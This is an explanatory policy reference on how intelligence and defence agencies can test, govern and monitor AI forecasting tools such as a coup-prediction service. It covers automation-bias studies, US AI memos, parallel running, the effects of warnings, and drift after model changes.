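In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After each answer, most participants received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The chance of switching after AI advice was about 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those who knew most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer, though the differences are modest and switching was sometimes right.

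Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates when it was wrong were roughly 8% and 18%. The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, but they were also much better at the task in practice rounds, and no lives depended on the answers.

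Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed almost equals the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds where the advice matched their first answer. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as rejecting the AI. The agency's trial can avoid this by separately analysing cases where the tool's advice differs from the analyst's first answer.

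*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They were strongly averse to relying on the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, but less so when the system explained its recommendations. So an agency can't assume that its analysts will trust a tool too much.

### Experiments with forecasters

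Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, prompted to follow good forecasting practice. Another group could consult the same model prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

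| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (control) | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good forecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Even the assistant that gave poor forecasts helped. When the researchers asked it directly about the migrants, its answer was almost six times the true figure. People may have ignored its numbers and benefited from discussing the question. The ranking of the two assistants depended on a single question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, so even 991 participants couldn't make up for having only six questions. An agency could include a deliberately poor forecast in its own trial, on practice questions only, to learn whether its analysts can tell it from a good one.

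AI forecasters have improved enormously since then, which changes the comparison that matters. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot on 30 questions from a prediction market that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming sorted the people who had an AI by how they had used it. (Lower Brier scores are better.)

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
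|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |

The 42 people with an AI averaged a score of about 0.136, barely better than people alone and much worse than the AI alone. The nine who used it to check their own guess did worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by always answering 50%. That is worrying, because checking a prior guess is what many agencies mean by keeping a human in the loop. But the groups are tiny, and people worked in teams of three. The styles of use also weren't assigned at random, so the nine best may simply have been better forecasters.

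Larger bodies of evidence show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The same team's earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found gains from combining the two when the human alone outperformed the AI alone, and losses when the AI was better. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) likewise found that no human-AI team beat the best model in a contest to predict which Kickstarter projects would raise the most money.

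Intelligence analysts have one advantage over most of these participants because they read embassy cables the tool has never seen. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did improve when they received patient information that the AI lacked. The agency's trial can measure whether cables improve coup forecasts as much.

### Raven Sentry

Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry, a US military model that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, as evidence of what AI could offer strategic warning. American intelligence staff in Kabul developed it from 2019. It searched unclassified data, such as weather, news, social media and commercial satellite images, for patterns that had preceded earlier attacks. Its alerts went to analysts, who compared them with other intelligence and could direct more surveillance to the area. This is a sensible use of an imperfect tool, since a false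 alarm wasted some surveillance time rather than causing an evacuation.

The Economist's *How America Built an AI Tool to Predict Taliban Attacks* (2024) reported that the model had reached 70% accuracy by October 2020. This figure is the precision of the model's strongest warnings. When the model put the probability of an attack at 80% to 90%, its highest range, an attack followed about 70% of the time, so the model was somewhat overconfident. The figure does not measure how many attacks the model missed.

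The 70% figure comes from the military itself, through Colonel Thomas Spahr, who served in the intelligence headquarters in Kabul and later wrote about the project. He judged the model about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. No outside evaluation seems to have been published, nor any count of the warnings or the base rate of attacks in the places it covered. In places where an attack happened most weeks, 70% would be unremarkable. The project ended with the American withdrawal in 2021, and nobody appears to have compared analysts who had the alerts with analysts who did not. Raven Sentry is therefore weak evidence that warning tools improve analysts' judgement, though it is a good example of how to use one.

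### Putting the forecast in front of an official

American intelligence analysts have official rules for expressing uncertainty. They appear in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. (ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the US intelligence agencies.) The first version, in 2007, followed the failed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which had used confidence language without explaining it, according to NIU, the National Intelligence University. The directive gives analysts two sets of terms and tells them to use one or the other:

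| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale suits common events better than coups. A country that the coup tool flags has a 5.4% chance of an attempt, so the approved wording is "very unlikely". The base rate of 0.6% is below the bottom of the scale. An official who reads "very unlikely" won't learn that the risk is nine times the average, or that it is high enough to justify extra intelligence collection. Even at 20%, where evacuation becomes worthwhile, the wording is only "unlikely". The report should give the number alongside the term.

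Analysts have long resisted putting numbers on their judgements. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to an article on the CIA's website. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that only a tiny share used the directive's scale.

The directive also tells analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and how it affects the judgement, and not to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. A briefing on Chad that followed these rules might read: "A coup attempt by 30 June is very unlikely (about 5%), but the risk is nine times the average for all countries. Of the last 67 countries the tool flagged, four had an attempt. We have low confidence in this estimate because the tool and our analysts relied on the same newspaper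 report."

Officials also need to be able to ask for more detail. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a CETaS study commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, recommends that British agencies present AI-enriched intelligence in layers. The main assessment should make sense to a reader with no technical background, and details of the system's performance and limits should be available on request. For the coup tool, the track record belongs in the main text, because an official can't interpret a flag without it.

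Nobody yet knows much about how analysts use such information. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, says it remains unclear how they respond to uncertainty estimates from AI models. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference among the comparable members of the public. Trained people do seem to take a tool's testing into account, but the cadets were given only a phrase, which a vendor can supply for any product. The agency's trial could give some analysts that phrase and others the count of four in 67, and compare how well each group uses the flags.

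## Deciding whether to act, and re-checking after changes

A year of testing will rarely give an official a clear verdict on a tool. The official can still decide sensibly, because the agency can accept the tool for some purposes and reject it for others. If four of a tool's 67 flags were correct, a new flag can justify asking an embassy to look more closely at the army, but it can't justify sending the staff home.

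### How much evidence each use needs

The table lists the minimum evidence an agency should have before each use. It is this reference's own proposal, not an official standard. Each row's requirements add to those in the rows above it.

| Use | Harm if the output is wrong | Least evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading | An analyst loses time or picks up a false idea | The vendor's definitions, a full log of past forecasts, and stable answers when the same input goes in twice |
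| Directing collection | Staff and satellites watch the wrong country | Two quarters of parallel running, or an earlier customer's log, with no sign that the flags do worse than the analysts' own list |
| Moving forces or evacuating staff | High costs, and a signal that other governments may misread | A refereed forward test, a red-team exercise with planted stories, a trial with analysts, and outside evidence that lifts the probability above the cost-loss ratio |
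| Action against a person | An innocent person is detained or killed | A sealed test on confirmed cases and non-cases, code review by cleared experts, and separate evidence that would justify the action without the tool |

The coup tool's flag means a 5.4% chance of an attempt, and evacuation becomes worthwhile at 20%. To reach 20%, the agency needs further evidence that is about 4.4 times as likely to turn up before a coup attempt as at other times. An attaché's report that a tank battalion has left its barracks might be enough. The new evidence has to come from a source the tool doesn't use, or the analyst will count the same evidence twice.

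The last row is strict because couriers, like spies among laboratory staff, are rare. If 100 people in a million are couriers, and a tool catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, only roughly 8% of the people it flags are couriers. Some real couriers will go free under this rule. A commander may want the tool in order to find people about whom nobody has any other evidence, and investigators can still use it to decide where to look. The National Research Council recommended that role for a failed polygraph test.

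### The rules in December 2026, and who signs

The main rule on how civilian agencies in the United States use AI is the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying AI. M-25-21's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An evacuation plainly affects safety, but an ambassador could keep the coup tool out of this category by saying that its flag was only one consideration among many. The memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes police forecasts of crime but not political forecasts.

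An agency with a high-impact tool must test it before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in development reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements if meeting them would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate that power, and must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and recertify it every year.

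Under M-25-21, an agency without access to a tool's code or data must still test it, for example by querying the tool or by giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. Giving the vendor test data is much weaker because it reveals the test cases to the vendor, which agencies should avoid under M-25-22.

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its high-impact rules. Until June 2026 they had their own rules in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which listed prohibited and high-impact uses and set minimum practices for managing their risks. High-impact uses included classifying a person as a terrorist. Toh and Ayoub thought the framework was weak, partly because chief AI officers could waive its minimum practices for a year and renew the waivers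 indefinitely.

President Trump replaced that system on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the October 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. It orders a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days (by 3 September) and standard testing methods within 120 days (by 3 October). The policy should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21. Neither the policy nor the testing methods seem to have been published, although parts of both may be classified.

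For now, the public rules for an intelligence agency consist mostly of principles. NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, calls for testing and validation, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It doesn't specify how accurate a tool must be or who must sign off on it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads it fairly favourably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. The privacy group EPIC takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

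The Pentagon also issued a manual in December 2024 on operational testing of AI-enabled systems. It is meant for acquisition programmes, so an office that subscribes to a forecasting service may never have to use it. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, but the team has until June 2027 to finish.

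The European Union's AI Act helps even less, because Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The exemption probably wouldn't cover the coup tool if a foreign ministry used it to write public travel advice. Even then, few of the Act's requirements would apply, because forecasting coups is not on its list of high-risk uses.

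An intelligence bureau that uses the coup tool may therefore not be required to have anyone sign an acceptance of risk. Any agency can still require a signature itself. The best person to sign is the official who would order the evacuation, because that official has to answer for the result and has good reason to read the test report before signing.

### Fewer people to do the testing

The Pentagon has cut the staff who would check such tools. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees tests of major weapons. He cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed deployment, and he expected the changes to save more than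 $300 million a year. According to Toh and Ayoub, the office was overseeing 268 weapons systems, some of which rely heavily on AI.

In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the Pentagon about the cuts. Capitol Releases' *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* reports that they were concerned that $74.5 billion of spending could go without oversight, and that they objected to the Pentagon's removal of further programmes from the office's list. They saw "no evidence" that the Pentagon had assessed the risks of the cuts. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites a review of the reorganisation published on 30 June by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Nobody seems to have traced a particular faulty system to the cuts, but such faults could take years to appear.

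The office would probably never have tested a subscription product like the coup tool. The cuts matter to its buyers mainly because fewer experts remain to write guidance or help. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI was also short of staff, with only three of ten authorised positions filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, an account of another GAO review. The problem predates the current administration. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. It found that contractors left basic details of their algorithms off the unit's worksheets, and that the Pentagon lacked the people and tools to check them.

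### Speed against testing

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfect AI. It wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. There is a good argument for moving quickly, because an untested tool may be wrong, but so may the analysts who work without it. During a two-year evaluation, a coup could surprise an embassy that the tool might have warned.

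The argument for testing first comes from past failures. Toh and Ayoub describe a headset that the Army ordered from Microsoft in a contract worth up to $22 billion. In 2022 auditors found that officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would accept it. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by the time a congressman revealed in 2023 that most soldiers in a test had reported at least one physical impairment. Tests can also bring benefits quickly. A Navy exercise off California exposed a fault in the software coordinating drone boats, which its maker, Anduril, says it then fixed.

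In a September 2026 letter, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked inspectors general to investigate two reported failures of military AI (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). According to public reports the senators cited, an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran, and the military called off an interdiction after AI put possibly invented information into an intelligence report. IANS notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure. If the Minab report is right, testing the model alone might have missed the problem, because the fault was in the data it received.

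The two sides disagree less about the aim than these exchanges suggest. In a letter earlier in the year, senators called rapid adoption of commercial AI "a legitimate objective" but complained that the Pentagon's strategy disregarded testing and validation, according to Capitol Releases. NSPM-11 requires both speed and testing. The two sides still disagree about which should take priority when there isn't time for both, and the answer depends on how the agency will use the tool.

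The coup tool example illustrates this with invented costs. Suppose the vendor's claim is either entirely true or worthless, and that the flags are random if it is worthless. Extra collection costs $50,000 per flag and saves $5 million per coup attempt caught. An evacuation costs $4 million and averts a loss of $20 million. For evacuations, assume a much better tool that raises only nine flags a year and still catches 3.6 attempts.

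| Use | Yearly gain if the claim is true | Yearly loss if the flags are random | How likely the claim must be to justify acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra collection, 67 flags | $14.6 million | $1.3 million | 8% |
| Evacuation, 9 flags | $36 million | $35 million | 49% |

An agency that thinks the vendor has even a one-in-ten chance of being right should start using the flags to direct collection straight away, and every quarter it waits costs it money on average. For evacuations, it should be about half convinced first, even with a tool far better than the one in the brochure. (The comparison is with having no warning at all. If the analysts' own list already catches most coup attempts, the gain from starting early is smaller in both rows.)

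Part of the Pentagon's argument also doesn't apply to this kind of tool. Falling behind China matters for drones and cyber defence, where the two sides may use their systems against each other, but a rival's faster adoption of AI does not make a coup in Chad more likely. The opposite worry is strongest for targeting, where critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI may move faster than people can authenticate its output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

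### Running the tool without acting on it

A natural compromise is to run the tool alongside existing methods without acting on its output, while the referee scores the forecasts as in the forward test. Hospitals tested the Epic sepsis model this way, with the alerts switched off. Since no one acts on the forecasts, they can't change the outcomes, and the referee can start recording the tool's accuracy on the day it arrives. Such a trial is easy to start under M-25-21, which exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices once the chief AI officer has certified them.

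The agency can learn more than it might expect from two quarters of parallel running. The tool described in the brochure would raise about 34 flags in that time, of which an average of 1.8 would be correct.

| Correct flags in two quarters | Chance if the brochure is true | Chance if the flags are random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 81% |
| One | 30% | 17% |
| Two or more | 54% | 2% |

Two early hits are therefore good evidence that the tool beats chance, although a list of last year's trouble spots would too. Showing that the tool catches 90% of coup attempts takes most of a decade, not two quarters. An agency that insists on parallel running until it has proof will never use the tool. It makes more sense to use the flags to direct intelligence collection after two quarters, if the results allow, and to wait longer before using them in evacuation decisions.

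It is harder to decide what to do when the tool forecasts a disaster during the trial. If it gives a 60% chance of a coup attempt in a country where the embassy is holding a children's party next week, embassy staff will want to know. American intelligence agencies also have a formal duty to warn people when they hold credible and specific information about an impending killing or kidnapping. An unproven tool's percentage probably isn't credible and specific enough to trigger that duty, but few officials would want to defend withholding it after someone had been killed or kidnapped.

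Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new drug seems to be saving or killing patients halfway through a trial, so they appoint a small independent committee that sees the interim results and can stop the trial. The referee could do the same job here. The plan would set a probability, say 50%, above which the referee must tell one named official, who can then check the country using other sources. The referee records each disclosure and scores those forecasts separately. This loses a little information about the tool, but it avoids withholding a warning of possible danger for the sake of a cleaner test.

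Parallel running also fails if the analysts using the existing method see the tool's forecasts. An analyst who knows the tool has flagged Chad will read the next cable from Chad differently, so the comparison is no longer between the tool and a method that works without it. Only the referee should receive the forecasts. The trial also needs an end date, because otherwise the pilot exemption lets the government keep using the tool permanently without the safeguards.

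### Warnings that change what happens

Once the US government starts acting on the flags, the tool's accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose the tool meets the rewritten claim, with 18 flags a year that catch 3.6 of 4 coup attempts. US officials privately warn each government concerned, and some of the plotters give up.

| Share of flagged attempts that the warnings avert | Apparent precision | Apparent sensitivity |
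|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% |
| Half | 10% | 82% |
| Three-quarters | 5% | 69% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The tool's forecasts are equally good in every row. An agency that strictly followed the contract's targets would cancel the contract in the last three rows, where the tool was preventing the most coups. If the vendor retrains the model on these outcomes, later forecasts will get worse, because the model will learn that mutinies and troop movements tend to be followed by quarters without coups.

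Acting on a forecast can also make a tool look more accurate than it is, because the action may help cause the predicted event. A president who hears of the warning may start dismissing officers, who then launch a coup early to save themselves. An evacuation could convince wavering soldiers that foreign governments expect the president to fall.

The simplest remedy is to sort the flags by what the government did. Extra satellite images don't prevent a coup, and evacuating non-essential embassy staff usually won't either, so those flags can be scored as usual. A private warning to the president, or troops sent to the region, might well change the outcome. Dropping those cases from the score, as The Markup did with the places that police had visited, would understate the tool's precision, because governments mostly act on the strongest warnings and the weak ones would be left.

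When a flag is followed by a warning and then no coup attempt, it is better to keep the flag in the count and report precision as a range. If 2 of 18 flags were followed by coup attempts, and 3 by a warning and then no attempt, precision is between 11%, if all three were false alarms, and 28%, if the warnings averted all three attempts. A panel can try to narrow the range by looking for evidence of a plot, such as orders, weapons or defectors' accounts. Arrests alone are weak evidence, because governments sometimes invent plots.

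Analysts can also compare countries just above the tool's threshold with countries just below it. If the threshold is 20%, a country at 21% and one at 19% are about equally likely to have a coup, but the government warned only the first, so a difference in outcomes suggests that the warnings had an effect. This method is standard in economics. It needs many cases near the threshold, so it is practical for riots in cities but not for coups, which are too rare.

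Randomisation would give the clearest answer, but it also faces the tightest ethical limits. The agency would act on a random half of the flags and leave the rest alone. It would need about 390 flags, or almost 22 years' worth, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of flags followed by an attempt. Leaving people in danger for that long to measure a product would be wrong, and the result would come too late. A lottery is fair only where the agency can't act on every flag anyway. If a collection team has time for 10 of 18 countries and no reason to prefer one over another, drawing lots harms nobody and shows whether the extra attention helps.

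If a tool identifies couriers, the agency could learn how many it misses by investigating a random sample of the people it did not flag, but that would mean intruding on the lives of people nobody suspects. In most democracies that would be unlawful or at least hard to defend. The agency can use old cases instead, and should admit that it doesn't know the tool's true sensitivity.

### Silent updates, replaced models and drift

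A good test result describes one version of the tool at one time, and it can become outdated even if the agency changes nothing. NSPM-11 requires contracts to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This is stronger than the notice of new features that M-25-22 asks agencies to consider. But NSPM-11 doesn't define "materially", so the agency still needs its own list of changes in the contract and its monthly check with saved inputs.

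M-25-21 more usefully defines a "significant modification" as a change to the tool, or to how people use it, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. By that definition, using the coup tool for evacuations after testing it only for collection is a significant modification, even if the software stays the same.

Replacing the underlying language model is the biggest change, and the tool's vendor may have no say in it. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its Claude models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Defense One reported in March 2026 that Indo-Pacific Command was among the organisations affected. A tool that runs on Claude one month and on a rival's model the next may look identical on screen, but its old accuracy figures no longer apply. Even if the new model is better, it could give 12% where the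 old one gave 22%, and a flag with a 20% threshold would disappear.

Such replacements are likely to become common, because NSPM-11 calls for rapid onboarding of models from several vendors. Using several vendors keeps the government from depending on one company, but a tool whose model changes every six months can never build up a long record on rare events.

A tool can also go wrong when the world changes, which engineers call drift. The classic example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from Google searches. It missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised the model. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the system overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. During the 2012–13 season, it predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for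 flu-like illness that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google had caused some of the error. Its engineers kept changing the search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, and this probably led more people to search for flu treatments whether or not they had flu. Such changes could make the flu model less accurate even if nobody changed the model itself. A simple projection from the CDC's reports, which were a couple of weeks old, was more accurate than Google's system. Combining the two was more accurate still, so the searches did contain useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

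Flu offered nearly ideal conditions for noticing drift, because official figures arrived every week. With four coup attempts a year, an agency could wait years before a fall in accuracy became obvious. It should therefore watch the tool's inputs and outputs, where changes show up much sooner. If the coup tool usually raises about 17 flags a quarter and suddenly raises 30, the agency can look for the cause by running its frozen version on the same feed. If the frozen version also raises 30, the cause is in the news or the data. If it raises 17, the vendor's software has changed.

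### When to retest and when to stop

Retesting everything after every change would be too expensive, and analysts would soon stop reporting changes. The effort should depend on what has changed.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new threshold | Nothing new; recalculate precision and sensitivity from the logged probabilities |
| A minor software update | Run old and new versions on the same 160 countries and compare the flags |
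| A source added or lost | Rerun the forecasts with and without it |
| A new underlying model | The red-team exercise and a new forward test, with the old version kept running if possible |
| A new use or region | Whatever the evidence table requires for that use, with regional results shown separately |
| An unusual number of flags | Run the frozen version on the same feed |
| A year without any known change | Rescore everything, including the baseline |

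After a minor update, some of the old evidence still applies. If the new version raises 16 of the old version's 17 flags with similar probabilities, the agency can reasonably treat it as the same tool. If it raises only nine of them, the agency starts a new record and returns the tool to uses that need less evidence. The plan should set the required level of agreement before the update arrives.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief recommends clear thresholds for pausing, updating, restricting or removing an AI tool. For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using a tool that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. Neither gives a numerical threshold, so the agency has to set its own. For evacuations, where a fifth of flags must be correct, the agency could stop relying on the tool if no more than 2 of the last 36 flags were correct. A tool whose flags are correct 20% of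 the time in the long run would fail that rule less than 2% of the time, while one whose flags are correct only 5.4% of the time would fail it about 69% of the time. The agency should count only flags on which the government did nothing likely to change the outcome, because otherwise a warning that helped prevent the predicted event would be counted as wrong.

An agency should pause the tool at once, without waiting for 36 flags, if it discovers something that makes the whole record doubtful, such as a model change the vendor hid or forecasts written by the vendor's staff. A single missed coup is not a reason to pause at once, since even a tool that catches 90% of attempts will miss one every two or three years. An agency that drops a tool after its first painful miss will end up trying one vendor after another.

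Someone who did not choose the product should have the power to pause it. The agency also needs a fallback. If its analysts stopped making their own quarterly list when the tool arrived, switching the tool off leaves the embassy with no warning, and officials will find reasons to keep it running. Maintaining the list takes a few days' work each quarter, and it also serves as the baseline in every later test.
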